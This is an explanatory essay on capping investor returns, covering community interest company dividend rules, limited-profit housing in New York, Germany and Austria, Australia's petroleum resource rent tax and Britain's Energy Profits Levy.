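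Paying dividends can also make it harder to get public money or contracts. HISEZ, a CIC in Inverness that supports other social enterprises, has shares but has promised not to pay dividends. It says in a profile published by the CIC Regulator (2022) that this promise allows it to serve as the local enterprise agency for the Highlands. A higher dividend cap would not benefit a company in this position.

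Six months after the 2014 reform, the regulator reported that more CICs were using shares and suggested that the new rules had helped, but the figures in the CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2014/2015* (2015) do not support this. The report lists 2,020 CICs with shares, down from 2,317 a year earlier. The two numbers may have been printed in the wrong order. If so, the number of CICs with shares rose by 15 percent, but the number of all CICs rose by 16 percent, so the share-issuing proportion stayed at about 22 percent. Six months was also a short time for a new rule to have much effect, especially since, according to the government's *Community interest companies guidance chapters*, a company limited by guarantee cannot convert to one with shares.

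The longer record shows no surge either. The table below uses yearly totals from the *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). The closure rate is the number of CICs dissolved during the year as a percentage of those on the register at year-end.

| Year to March | New CICs | CICs on the register | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,824 | 4,905 | 9.8% |
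| 2014 | 2,494 | 9,177 | 10.6% |
| 2015 (reform in October 2014) | 2,569 | 10,639 | 10.4% |
| 2016 | 2,727 | 11,922 | 12.0% |
| 2017 | 2,812 | 13,055 | 12.8% |
| 2018 | 2,844 | 14,254 | 11.4% |
| 2020 | 5,106 | 18,904 | 10.0% |
| 2025 | 8,376 | 37,081 | 10.3% |

Yearly registrations rose by 37 percent in the three years to March 2014, but by 11 percent in the three years after March 2015. These totals include companies without shares, so they could hide a change among companies with shares. But if new companies had the same mix of types as the 2013 register, about 330 of those formed in the year of the reform could pay private investors. Doubling that number would have added about 330 registrations a year, but yearly registrations rose by 275 over the next three years. A boom in companies that could pay private investors is therefore unlikely, unless registrations of other companies fell.

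The large increase came in the year to March 2020, which began four and a half years after the reform. By then founders could register a CIC online, and over three quarters of applications were made that way. In April 2014 the government had also introduced a tax relief for people investing in social enterprises, so either change could have caused a surge in investment soon afterward. The absence of a surge is more informative because both changes were encouraging investors at once.

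Burgess had also said that the limit per share contributed to a high failure rate. It could not have contributed much, since it didn't apply to almost nine tenths of CICs. In the CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2013/2014* (2014), 36 percent of CICs cited access to finance as the key reason for failure, but that includes difficulty getting grants and ordinary loans. The closure rate rose in the two years after the reform, and by 2025 it was back to about its earlier level. *Community Interest Company dissolution rates* (2024), by Kasem, Balteanu and colleagues, also found that CICs closed at a lower average rate than other companies between 2018 and 2023, although the CICs that closed were younger.

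There is less evidence on dividends. In 2013, Burgess wrote that very few CICs had declared one in eight years and that almost all of those had calculated it incorrectly. The yearly totals published since then cover companies formed and closed, but not how many have shares or pay dividends, so they can't be used to tell whether dividends became more common. A CIC that declares a dividend must state the amount per share in its annual report to the regulator. CICs filed 23,202 of these reports in the year to March 2025, and counting the dividends in them would test the reform much better than counting registrations.

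### Directors' pay

Neither dividend cap applies to pay. A CIC can pay directors for serving on the board and pay them wages for other work. The regulator's example is a director who works as a chef in the company's café. The regulator expects directors' pay to be reasonable, transparent and affordable, but there is no fixed limit.

Suppose four founders own all the shares of a CIC that would make a profit of £100,000 after paying them normal salaries. They can take £35,000 of this as dividends. If they instead raise their salaries by £20,000 each, profit falls to £20,000 and the maximum dividend to £7,000. Before tax, they receive £87,000 on top of their normal salaries instead of £35,000, and the amount left for the community falls from £65,000 to £13,000. This is cost padding, and it works even better for people who own the company and set its salaries than it did for the managers Alchian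 and Kessel described.

A CIC must disclose directors' remuneration in its public report, but wages for other work may appear only in its accounts. Oversight has also been light. The CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2019* (2020) describes that year's investigations as the first to use the office's formal powers, about 15 years after it opened. In the year to March 2025, the regulator received 36 complaints, two of them about directors' pay, and opened no formal investigations.

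There is little sign that founders commonly overpay themselves. Helen Haugh and Kate Thirlaway interviewed founders and leaders of CICs for research summarized in the regulator's 2015 report. They found that many had postponed or given up pay to keep their companies going. One founder of a healthcare company reported putting in far more than they had ever taken out. Founders can use extra pay to get around the cap only if their CIC has profits to spare, and many CICs have none.

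### Buying investors out at a fixed multiple

A CIC can't offer investors a profit by buying back their shares, because the regulations forbid it to pay more than the paid-up value. Some other companies with a social purpose issue capped investor shares, which they agree to buy back at a fixed multiple of the original price. A trust, a foundation or the staff can hold the voting shares, so that investors don't control the company while they wait to be bought out. Once the company has bought back all their shares, the investors have no further claim on its profits.

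Suppose investors put £500,000 into such a company at a multiple of three, so it must eventually pay them £1.5 million. It makes £200,000 a year and spends half of that buying back shares. The buyout takes 15 years and gives investors a return of about 18 percent a year. If the company instead pays all £1.5 million at the end of the 15 years, the return is 7.6 percent a year.

The company has a reason to delay, because the price doesn't rise while investors wait. A contract can prevent this by committing a fixed share of each year's profit to the buyout, but higher salaries would still slow the buyout by reducing profit. If the company in the example pays its staff an extra £50,000 a year, the buyout takes 20 years and the investors' return falls to about 14 percent.

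The same £500,000 invested in a CIC with the same profit could earn dividends of up to £70,000 a year, or 14 percent. If profit rises to £1 million, the maximum dividend rises to £350,000 a year, or 70 percent, and can continue for as long as the investors keep their shares. The company with capped shares would finish buying out its investors after three years at that profit. Since 2014, the CIC rules have limited investors' share of profit but not the return on their investment, whereas a fixed multiple limits that return.

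A low cap on returns suits a business that is likely to survive. If nine out of ten companies that cap returns at three times the investment fail before paying anything, investors lose most of their money on average. Founders of a very risky company must therefore offer a much higher cap or find investors willing to lose money for the sake of its purpose.

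## Limited-profit housing in New York, Germany and Austria

New York, West Germany and Austria all gave tax relief to housing companies whose owners accepted a low return. A well-located building can eventually be worth many times what its owners invested, so all three limits cost owners more over time. More than half of the rental homes in New York's program left it, mostly after owners gained the right to leave. West Germany abolished its limit. Austria kept its limit, and about a quarter of its households live in homes that limited-profit associations own or manage, according to *Limited Profit Housing Associations in Austria* (2022).

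### The Mitchell-Lama bargain

New York State started the Mitchell-Lama program in 1955 to get homes built for people with moderate incomes. The state or a city lent a developer up to 95 percent of the cost at low interest and waived much of the property tax. In return, officials controlled the rents and capped owners' dividends at 6 percent a year on the money they had invested themselves.

Under the dividend rules in the New York State Senate's *Payments from earnings* (2014), a company that paid less than 6 percent one year could make up the difference later. With official approval, it could use surplus income to pay down its debts. Directors and officers needed official approval for any salary, which made it harder for owners to take out profit as pay, something the founders of a British community interest company can do. For loans made after July 1969, officials could allow a higher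 dividend.

Investors could gain from tax benefits as well as the dividend. The builder of Starrett City, a large Brooklyn development, took over the project after a change in tax law let investors claim tax benefits from it, according to the New York housing research group CHPC (2007).

### How owners got the right to leave

The 1955 law did not let companies leave the program. *Legislative History of the Mitchell-Lama Buy-Out Provision*, which takes the tenants' side, describes how this changed. In 1957 the legislature let owners leave after 35 years, but they had to repay the taxes they had been spared and hand over any surplus. Developers were building slowly, and mostly cooperatives, which their residents own together. Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted more rental housing, so in 1959 the state cut the wait to 15 years and dropped the repayments. It raised the wait to 20 years in 1960.

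Under the current law, *N.Y. Private Housing Finance Law Section 35* (Public.Law), a company with a loan from after May 1, 1959 can leave the program 20 years after its first residents move in. It must pay off its mortgage but does not need official consent. The building then goes to the shareholders, and the limit on profit ends.

The right to leave may have helped get more homes built. Construction of rentals overtook construction of cooperatives after the change, according to *Testimony*, by Mironova, Thompson and Stein for the Community Service Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for affordable housing. But Rockefeller's government also halved the share of the cost that owners had to pay and created a new agency to finance housing, so the right to leave may not have been the cause.

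New York also had an older program, dating from 1926, that gave owners tax relief in exchange for a 6 percent limit on profit. The law gave shareholders nothing to gain by leaving. If a company closes, *N.Y. Private Housing Finance Law Section 88* (Public.Law) limits shareholders to the face value of their shares plus unpaid dividends. The rest goes to the state or city, much as an asset lock would require.

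This did not stop owners from leaving. The New York City Comptroller (2004) reported that state officials had let some owners transfer their buildings to new companies outside the program, apparently without legal authority. The older program had lost 3,378 of its 9,544 homes by 2004.

### What an owner gained by leaving

Suppose a building with 300 apartments cost $10 million, and its owners paid 5 percent of that, or $500,000. They may take a dividend of up to $30,000 a year. Decades later, rents average $900 a month, but similar apartments nearby rent for $1,800. If the owners leave the program, they must pay full property tax. For simplicity, assume a new loan costs as much each year as the old one.

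| Per year | Under the limit | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3,240,000 | $6,480,000 |
| Running costs | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Property tax | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Loan payments | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| Left for the owners | $30,000 | $2,070,000 |

Leaving the limited-profit program multiplies the owners' income by 69. The dividend is so small partly because it is a percentage of the owners' original investment, which doesn't grow with inflation or the building's value.

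But leaving only pays if rents can rise enough to cover the extra tax. In this example, rents must rise by about 37 percent before the owners earn more than they did under the limit. At Ridgemont Park in Rochester, the first Mitchell-Lama development to leave, rents rose by an average of 40 percent in 1984. The same increase in this example would give the owners about $126,000 a year, or four times their dividend. If rents could rise by only 20 percent, the owners would lose money by leaving.

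### When and where homes left

Mironova and colleagues count about 67,000 rented homes built under the program in New York City. About a third had left the program by 2005, and only 31,000 remained in 2018.

When a building leaves Mitchell-Lama, its apartments become subject to rent stabilization, which limits yearly rent increases, if its first residents moved in before 1974. Owners of newer buildings can charge market rents immediately. The best yearly figures on these exits, in the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Changes to the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock in NYC in 2025* (2026), cover only the homes that moved from Mitchell-Lama to rent stabilization.

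| Years | Homes that became rent-stabilized | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | 2,984 | 332 |
| 2003–2005 | 1,240 | 413 |
| 2006–2007 | 5,557 | 2,779 |
| 2008–2015 | 663 | 83 |
| 2016–2019 | 1,302 | 326 |
| 2020–2025 | 104 | 17 |

Almost half of these homes left in 2006 and 2007, at the height of the property boom, and very few left during the financial crisis that followed. The drop in departures after 2019 also fits the idea that owners leave when they expect much higher rents. Until June 2019, an apartment could drop out of rent stabilization if it became vacant and its rent was high enough, so an owner who left Mitchell-Lama could hope to reach market rents as tenants moved out. No homes made the switch in the five years after the state ended that rule. The pandemic and the smaller number of old buildings still in the program could also have contributed.

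The locations of the exits also suggest that high rents led owners to leave, at least in the boom years. Up to 2004, about as many homes had left the program in the Bronx as in Manhattan, so high rents can't explain all of the early exits. But nine of the eleven developments whose owners had given notice of leaving by then were in Manhattan. CityRealty, a property website, reports that a later count by the comptroller found 12,603 more homes had left since 2004. Manhattan had 62 percent of these, although it had a third of the rented homes still under the limit in 2004.

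The Furman Center's *High-Opportunity Neighborhoods in NYC are Losing Affordable Housing* found a similar pattern across all the city's subsidized rentals. Between 2002 and 2011, asking rents were about $400 a month higher in neighborhoods where buildings left their programs than in those where they stayed.

Owners who stayed also benefited from the right to leave, because they could ask to be paid for staying. Mironova and colleagues write that the city kept thousands of rented homes affordable only by transferring billions of public dollars to landlords. If so, the public paid twice for the same limit on rents, first to build the homes and later to keep their owners from leaving.

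### Why most cooperatives stayed

Residents of a Mitchell-Lama cooperative could also gain a lot by leaving the program. The residents of Southbridge Towers in Lower Manhattan, who had paid an average of about $17,500 for their apartments, voted to leave. According to the New York news site City Limits, the plan for leaving predicted that a one-bedroom apartment could sell for $550,000, with $325,000 going to the seller after a transfer fee.

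But by 2018, only about 5,000 of the city's 69,000 cooperative apartments, or 7 percent, had left the program, compared with 54 percent of the rentals. Location explains some of the gap, since a smaller share of the cooperatives than of the rentals were in Manhattan.

How landlords and cooperatives decide whether to leave probably matters more. A landlord can decide alone, takes all the gain and doesn't live with the higher rents. A cooperative needed the votes of two thirds of its residents. Many may have wanted to stay in their homes, in which case they would pay higher taxes and might never collect the sale price. The state has since made leaving harder. Public.Law's *N.Y. Private Housing Finance Law Section 35-A* requires approval from 80 percent of all apartments, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a vote fails, the cooperative generally has to wait five years for another.

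### Neglect near the exit date

Owners who know when they can leave a limited-profit program may spend less on repairs beforehand if they expect to sell soon, or if they want tenants to move out so they can rent to people who will pay more. Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) tested this with New York City's records of the most serious housing violations, such as lead paint or a lack of heat. They compared violations at Mitchell-Lama buildings over the ten years around the date when each could first leave, adjusting for location, building characteristics and the number of inspections citywide.

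Violations rose by an average of 3.5 in the year before the date, 2.5 in the year itself and 6.35 in the year after. Scofield and colleagues conclude that the chance to leave drives owners to neglect their buildings. The timing is consistent with this, but the largest increase came after the date, when some buildings may already have left, so some of that increase could reflect new owners with large debts rather than landlords preparing to leave. Mironova and colleagues report that the boards of some cooperatives also put off repairs to leave sooner.

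### West Germany's limit and the Neue Heimat scandal

West Germany's limited-profit housing companies paid no corporation tax. In exchange, they had to limit rents to what covered their costs, limit dividends to 4 percent of paid-in capital, and put the rest of their profit back into housing. An owner who left got back only the capital paid in, so the reserves stayed in the company. By the late 1980s there were about 1,800 of these companies, with more than 3 million homes. Many belonged to cities, churches, trade unions or their own tenants.

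The largest limited-profit housing company in Germany was Neue Heimat, which belonged to the trade unions. In 1982 the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that its senior managers had secretly profited from companies that did business with it and its tenants. The company was also deeply in debt, and in 1986 the unions sold it to a bakery owner for one mark. They took it back within weeks when its lenders objected.

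The 4 percent limit could not have prevented this, because it applied to dividends, and the managers had made their money through suppliers. ZIA, which represents Germany's property industry, argues that the limit was partly to blame. In its view, Neue Heimat had no drive to run its business well and took on too many projects with too little capital. That explanation would fit McCulloch's 1843 warning about side ventures. But companies without a limit also overexpand and have dishonest managers, and most of the other limited-profit companies had no comparable scandal.

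The parliamentary committee that investigated Neue Heimat found that limited-profit housing "must be preserved" and strengthened, as quoted in Die Linke im Bundestag's *Gemeinnützigkeit statt Profitlogik* (2017), a paper by left-wing members of parliament. The committee also warned against using the scandal to discredit companies that had behaved properly.

Aehnelt writes that the government had originally planned to reform the law, but suddenly abolished the status as part of a tax reform. Its main argument came from a 1985 expert commission, which considered the tax privileges outdated. Parliament passed the reform on June 23, 1988, according to Spars, and it took effect in 1990.

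### What happened after abolition

Once the limit was gone, owners could keep the reserves their companies had built up under it, and some sold the companies to investors. In 2004 Berlin sold GSW, which had about 65,000 homes, for €405 million, and the buyers also took on its debts. The same year, a public pension insurer sold GAGFAH, which had about 80,000 homes, to the American investment firm Fortress. Both had been limited-profit companies until 1990.

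Many other owners did not sell, and housing cooperatives still own about 2 million homes in Germany. By law, a member who leaves a cooperative is normally entitled to the money they paid in but not to a share of the reserves. Members therefore had much less to gain from the end of the limit than a city or pension insurer that owned a whole company.

The effect on rents is much harder to measure. Many homes remained under separate rent limits that came with public loans, and some cities chose to keep rents low. Reunification also changed the demand for housing in the same year that the limit on returns ended. Comparing rents before and after 1990 would not separate the effect of ending the limit from these other influences, and no similar group of companies kept the old status to serve as a comparison.

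### Germany's new status in 2025

Germany brought back a tax status for limited-profit housing on January 1, 2025, according to *Neue Wohngemeinnützigkeit startet am 1. Januar 2025* (2024) by BBU, the Berlin and Brandenburg housing federation. Providing cheap housing now counts as a charitable purpose, and because German charities generally can't pay any profits to private owners, the old 4 percent dividend has been reduced to zero.

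The new status also applies only to homes for people below an income limit. The rule, quoted in Haus des Stiftens' *Wohngemeinnützigkeit wird wieder eingeführt*, sets the limit at five times the standard welfare payment, or six times for single people and single parents. For a single person in 2025, that was about €3,380 a month. The landlord has to check income only at the start of a tenancy, so tenants don't lose their homes if they later earn more.

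In Germany, the rent must be below the market level, but the draft law did not specify by how much. In *Stellungnahme zur Einführung einer Neuen Wohngemeinnützigkeit*, Kuhnert asked parliament whether a discount of 2 or 5 percent would be enough and proposed requiring 20 percent. Without a set minimum, a landlord could try to keep most of the tax relief rather than pass it on to tenants.

The reward is also small. The tenants' association Mieterbund estimated the tax relief at €1,000 to €2,000 per home each year for companies that had been paying tax, and argued that few would find this attractive without investment grants. A landlord who could charge €200 a month more on the open market would lose €2,400 a year in rent, more than the tax relief. *Neue Wohngemeinnützigkeit* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), estimates that about 100 organizations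 and 105,000 tenants would benefit at first, far fewer than under the old system.

### Cost-based rents in Austria

Austrian limited-profit associations rent out about 650,000 homes, 40 percent of the country's rented homes, according to Kossl in *The economic benefits of affordable housing*. An association sets rents separately for each building. Koessl explains in *The price dampening effect of limited profit housing in Austria* that it must charge exactly what it needs to cover the building's construction, financing and maintenance.

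An association can still make a surplus, for example from interest on its own money invested in a building. The law limits owners' returns to a few percent a year on their paid-in capital. Sociology Lens' *The economic and distributional impacts of affordable housing* describes how associations reinvest their surpluses for current and future residents. Money from older buildings therefore helps pay for new ones. Owners who sell their shares can also get back no more than they paid in, so they can't collect the reserves through the sale price.

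Every association must belong to an auditing federation, which audits its accounts and checks whether it has followed the law. Provincial governments supervise the associations and can act on what the auditors find. The federation also represents the associations in public, so it has a reason to protect their reputation. That could make it strict with a badly run association, or slow to publicize problems.

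Critics object that cost-based rents give an association little reason to avoid padding its costs. If it lets construction costs rise by €100 per square meter and recovers the money over 30 years at 3 percent interest, the rent rises by about 43 cents per square meter a month. An auditor may catch obvious waste, but will find it harder to tell whether a slightly cheaper design would have been just as good. Competition may limit costs more effectively, because an association with high costs has to charge high rents and could struggle to find tenants where private landlords charge little more.

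### What the rent studies found

The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) has published two main studies of the associations. Its *Economic effects of non profit housing* (2021) used a machine-learning method called a random forest to estimate how much tenants benefit, then put the results into a model of the whole economy. It estimated that the associations add €600 million to €900 million to yearly output, compared with a hypothetical Austria without them. The estimate depends heavily on what would replace the associations, which nobody can observe.

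The second study, *The Price-Dampening Effect of Non-profit Housing* (Klien, Huber and colleagues, 2023), looked at the associations' effect on other landlords. It used census and register data from the past 50 years to compare rents in regions where the associations had different shares of the market. Where that share was 10 percent higher, unregulated private rents were 30 to 40 cents per square meter lower, or about 5 percent. For a 70-square-meter apartment, this is €21 to €28 a month. WIFO attributes the difference to competition, since a private landlord has to charge less when tenants can find a cheaper home nearby.

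That explanation is plausible because associations own so many of the country's rented homes. But associations don't choose where to build at random. They may build more where land is cheap or where the local government subsidizes housing, and either could lower private rents too. The studies' backers also had an interest in the results. The associations' federation commissioned the first study, and two of the federation's staff helped write the second, which the city of Vienna paid for.

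### Who can take the reserves

The German and Austrian systems both began under a German law of 1940, which Austria used until it passed its own in 1979. Both countries combined low dividends with cost-based rents, so low dividends can't explain why the German system ended and the Austrian one survived. New York's dividend limit was higher than Germany's, but under either limit, the owner of a building like the one in the example would have had a strong reason to leave the system if allowed to.

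The difference between New York and Austria is clearer. Suppose a company's owners paid in €10 million, and its homes are worth €500 million more than its debts. Under the Mitchell-Lama rules, owners who had waited 20 years could pay off the mortgage and keep the €500 million. Under the Austrian rules, they can sell their shares for only €10 million. Rising property prices therefore increase what owners gain by leaving in New York, but not in Austria.

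Under the Austrian rules, an investor who bought an association's shares for €10 million could still try to get the other €490 million by having its limited-profit status removed or by making it sell homes cheaply to another company the investor owns. Investors have tried to take over associations for their property, so it matters that provincial governments can refuse to approve a change of owner. New York's older program had a similar limit on what shareholders could take, but it failed because officials let owners withdraw their buildings from the program.

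Rules of this kind stop protecting the reserves if parliament repeals them, as West Germany's parliament did. Austrian associations may be safer because so many voters live in their homes. But West Germany's companies also housed millions of people, so size alone may not be enough to protect them, especially after a scandal.

A permanent limit also makes it harder to attract private investors. Austria's associations can rely on their own reserves, public loans and owners whose main aim is not profit. New York wanted private developers to build quickly, so it allowed them to leave the program and could not easily withdraw that option later. Sweet and Hack (1989), in *Mitchell-Lama Buyouts*, argued that stopping owners from leaving could violate the US Constitution's protection of contracts and discourage developers from joining future programs. They recommended letting owners leave but protecting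 their tenants through rent stabilization, subsidies and limits on eviction.

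## Taxes on petroleum profits above a threshold in Australia and Britain

In Australia and Britain, the oil and gas under the seabed belong to the nation, so both governments want a share of what companies earn from them. But companies might not drill if the government takes too much. Since 1988, Australia has dealt with this by taxing a project only after its investors have earned a set return. That threshold could grow so quickly that a profitable gas project owed none of this tax for decades. Britain added a levy to its existing taxes in 2022, after prices had jumped. The levy took effect at once, but the government changed its terms three times in under three years.

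### Taxing only what investors don't need

Economic rent is any return above the minimum investors need to go ahead with a project. In theory, a government can take a share of it without discouraging investment. Suppose a project costs $1,000 and brings in $1,100 a year later, and its investors need a return of 10 percent. If the government pays 40 percent of the cost and takes 40 percent of the receipts, investors put in $600 and get back $660. They still earn 10 percent, so the project remains worth doing.

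Few governments want to pay 40 percent of the cost of a well that may turn out to be dry. Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax (PRRT) instead lets a company deduct its spending from later receipts. A guide from the Australian Taxation Office, ATO's *How to work out your PRRT liability* (2025), gives the calculation for each project:

tax = 40% × (receipts − deductions).

If deductions exceed receipts, the company owes nothing and carries the rest forward. To make up for the wait, the unused amount grows each year by an uplift rate:

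next year's deductions = unused deductions × (1 + uplift rate) + new spending.

The uplift increases a company's unused deductions each year, much like the yearly increase in OpenAI's caps. When the tax began, the uplift rate was 15 percentage points above the interest rate on long-term government bonds. In 1991 the government cut the margin to 5 points for the cost of building and running a project, but kept 15 points for exploration in the five years before a production license. Companies had to use up the deductions with the lower uplift first, so their exploration deductions kept growing in the meantime.

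### A profitable project that owes nothing for 31 years

Suppose government bonds pay 5 percent, so the uplift is 20 percent for exploration and 10 percent for everything else. A company spends $1.2 billion on exploration and $10 billion building a gas project. The project then brings in $1.6 billion a year after running costs for 40 years, a return of about 14 percent a year.

| End of year | Construction costs still to deduct | Exploration costs still to deduct | Tax for the year |
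|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 billion | $1.2 billion | None |
| 5 | $6.3 billion | $3.0 billion | None |
| 10 | $0.4 billion | $7.4 billion | None |
| 20 | None | $7.0 billion | None |
| 30 | None | $1.5 billion | None |
| 32 | None | None | $0.5 billion |

The company finishes deducting its construction costs in year 11. By then, its exploration deductions have reached $7.8 billion and are growing by almost $1.6 billion a year, nearly as fast as its income can reduce them. It first owes tax in year 32, after earning about $50 billion on an investment of $11.2 billion. Over 40 years it pays $5.6 billion. With an uplift of 10 percent a year on all deductions, it would start paying in year 13 and pay $17.5 billion.

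Small changes in the accounts can greatly affect how much tax a company owes. If the company labeled $50 million of its construction costs as exploration, its deductions would grow faster than its income and it would never owe any tax.

A high uplift can also reward cost padding. If a company spends an extra dollar on exploration and uses the deduction nine years later, the deduction has grown to $5.16 and saves $2.06 in tax. For a company that can raise money at 8 percent, that saving is worth $1.03 today, more than the dollar it spent. The company gains only if it eventually owes enough tax to use the deduction.

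### What the Callaghan Review found

By 2016, Australia was becoming a leading exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), but revenue from the tax was falling. The government asked the economist Mike Callaghan to find out why. His report, the Australian Treasury's *Petroleum Resource Rent Tax Review* (2017), found that the tax suited oil better than gas. An oil project can start paying the tax within a few years of starting production. A gas project costs far more and takes longer to build, so its deductions have more time to grow. In the review's example of a gas project, payments began in year 36 with the higher uplift on exploration and in year 18 with the lower one.

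However, the review rejected claims that the big offshore gas projects would never pay the tax. Since 1991, a company with several projects had been required to transfer exploration deductions to any project already paying the tax, which used the deductions up before they could grow much. The review projected revenue of A$106 billion by 2050 with these transfers and A$72 billion without them. Cutting the exploration uplift to 5 points would add about A$19 billion. These projections assumed an oil price of US$65 a barrel. At US$45, the total by 2050 fell to A$18 billion, and at US$100 it rose to A$232 billion.

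Gas companies had some of the same opportunities to shift profit as insurers that own pharmacies. The tax applies to gas as it comes out of the ground, not to the liquefied gas, but the same company often does both the extraction and the liquefaction, so there is no market price between the two stages. A 14-step formula could set a price by splitting the leftover profit equally between the stages, and the profit assigned to the liquefaction plant escaped the tax. The review called the method complex and opaque, and recommended using prices from comparable sales more.

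The review concluded that the tax was not discouraging investment, because companies had just invested very large sums. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that doesn't expect to pay the tax for decades has little reason to be put off by it, and nobody can count the projects that companies decided against. Companies told the review that the tax was working as intended, although the industry had opposed it in the 1980s, arguing that it would discourage investment.

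### What the uplift is for

Oil companies see the uplift as the return they need for taking the risk of a petroleum project, so they think they should owe no tax until they have earned it. The Australian Treasury review preferred a lower uplift rate that covers only the risk of never being able to use a deduction.

In the review's example, a company again spends $1,000 and receives $1,100 a year later. With an uplift of 5 percent, its deduction grows to $1,050, so it pays 40 percent of the remaining $50, or $20. That leaves it with $1,080, which is 8 percent more than it spent. By the review's reasoning, the return is still 10 percent, the same as without the tax, because the deduction is much safer than the project and should be valued at a safe interest rate. The deduction will save $420 in tax next year, which is worth $400 today at a safe rate of 5 percent. The company has therefore effectively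 put in $600, and its receipts after tax, leaving out the deduction, are $660.

This is correct if the company is almost certain to use the deduction and values it accordingly. But a company that requires 10 percent on all its money will turn the project down. An explorer that finds nothing and has no other taxable project loses its deductions, so it pays the full cost of failure, though it would have kept only part of the profit from a discovery. The theory also depends on companies taking on every project that meets their required return. A multinational with a limited number of engineers may instead send them to a country where the same work earns more after tax.

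Some of what looks like rent may also be a reward for finding oil more cheaply than others could. The review acknowledged that this reward is hard to separate from the value of the oil itself. Taxing it gives companies less reason to improve.

### The changes of 2019 and 2023

The review recommended that major changes apply only to new projects, because companies had invested on the basis of the old rules. But from July 2019 the government cut uplift rates for existing offshore projects as well as new ones and removed onshore projects from the tax, according to Tang's *Proposed changes to PRRT system from 1 July 2019*. Unused exploration deductions now grow at no more than 5 percentage points above the bond rate, according to the ATO's *PRRT deductible expenditure*.

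Since July 2023, certain LNG producers have been able to deduct no more than 90 percent of a year's receipts. At least 10 percent is therefore taxable, and the minimum tax is

40% × 10% = 4% of receipts.

A project with receipts of $2 billion would owe at least $80 million, however large its deductions. The company can use the disallowed deductions in later years, with an uplift, so the limit partly makes tax due earlier instead of increasing the total.

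The tax had raised more than A$33 billion by 2017. The Australia Institute's *Submission to the Treasury Laws Amendment Tax Accountability and Fairness Bill 2023* (2024) puts average revenue over the previous five years at A$1.2 billion a year, about 3.5 percent of petroleum receipts of A$34 billion. The institute is a think tank that campaigns for higher gas taxes. The government expected the new limit to add A$2.4 billion over its four-year budget period.

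Debate continued after the reforms. The Point's *60 leading economists urge Albanese government to tax gas exports* (2026) reports on a November 2026 letter that called for a 25 percent tax on gas exports or a similar policy. The Australia Institute's *Australia's Gas Giveaway* estimates the revenue at A$17 billion a year, but bases this on the years after mid-2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. A tax on sales would also take money from projects that had not yet recovered their costs, a problem the 1988 design avoided. The government has rejected calls for a gas export tax, according to Independent Australia's *The natural gas tax battle has been lost but the war grinds on*.

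### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

When gas and oil prices soared in 2022, Britain's permanent taxes already took 40 percent of profits from North Sea production. Britain then added the Energy Profits Levy on top of these taxes. The levy's rates and dates below are from *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), a guide by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster.

| Date of change | Levy | Levy plus permanent taxes | Planned end of levy |
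|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 |

The levy makes no allowance for the return investors need. Companies also can't reduce it with losses carried forward under the permanent taxes, so a company that lost money for years before 2022 could still owe the levy on the first profits it made afterward. The levy ends early only if average oil and gas prices both stay below set levels for six months.

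To keep companies investing, the government gave them an extra deduction. At first, a company that invested £100 could deduct £180 from the profits subject to the levy, which saved it £45. When the rate rose to 35 percent, the government cut the deduction to £129 for most investment, so the saving stayed at about £45. In November 2024 it abolished the extra deduction for most investment, so a company that invested £100 could deduct only £100, which saved it £38 at a rate of 38 percent.

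Revenue from the levy depends heavily on energy prices. In October, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecast that the levy would raise £9 billion over the five years to March 2031, up from £2.5 billion in the March 2026 forecast. War in the Middle East raised prices between the two forecasts, and the OBR now expects the levy to last until September 2029, two years longer than it expected in March.

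All the North Sea taxes together should raise £5.1 billion in the year to March 2027, but companies have found that they can pay less of the permanent taxes by merging. When a company with a large stock of old losses merges with a profitable one, the combined company can deduct those losses. The OBR expects recent and future mergers to cost the government £2.1 billion over six years. Mergers don't reduce the levy, because companies can't deduct the old losses from the profits it taxes.

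The levy's permanent successor will take 35 percent of revenue above set prices, according to Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation*. *Comment from the IC today* (2025), a magazine comment copied to an investors' message board, puts the thresholds at $90 a barrel for oil and 90 pence a therm for gas. If oil sells for $110, a company would pay 35 percent of $20, or $7 a barrel. The company could not reduce that bill by padding its costs, but a company whose field has very high costs could owe the charge while making little profit. The OBR forecasts oil slightly above $70 and gas at about 70 pence from late 2028, and at those prices the new charge would raise nothing.

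### How a later charge affects an investment

Suppose a company spends £100 million on a field that later brings in £150 million after running costs. The company has other profits, so it can deduct the £100 million immediately. The table leaves out interest and the extra investment deductions.

| Tax rate when the company invests | Tax rate when the field earns money | Cost after tax relief | Income after tax | Gain or loss |
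|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | £60 million | £90 million | £30 million gain |
| 78% | 78% | £22 million | £33 million | £11 million gain |
| 40% | 78% | £60 million | £33 million | £27 million loss |
| 78% | 40% | £22 million | £90 million | £68 million gain |

If the tax rate stays constant, even at a very high level, the company gets back one and a half times what it put in. If the rate rises sharply after the company has spent the money, the same field makes a loss. Higher prices reduced this effect for companies that already had fields in 2022. If the field's income doubled to £300 million, the company would keep £66 million and still make a small profit.

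A temporary levy could even encourage companies to invest now in fields that will earn most of their money after it ends. But they would have to believe that the levy will end on time, and the government has already postponed its end date three times. A company with no current profits also gets no immediate tax relief.

### The dispute over North Sea investment

The industry argues that the levy is driving away investment and jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry* (2025) reports that the government dismissed those complaints when it kept the levy in November 2025. In the debate that followed, an opposition MP repeated what companies had told her about jobs, investment and production, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025). The Treasury minister James Murray replied that the levy would end in 2030 or sooner.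 Companies know their own plans best, but they would also pay less tax if their arguments persuaded the government to cut the levy.

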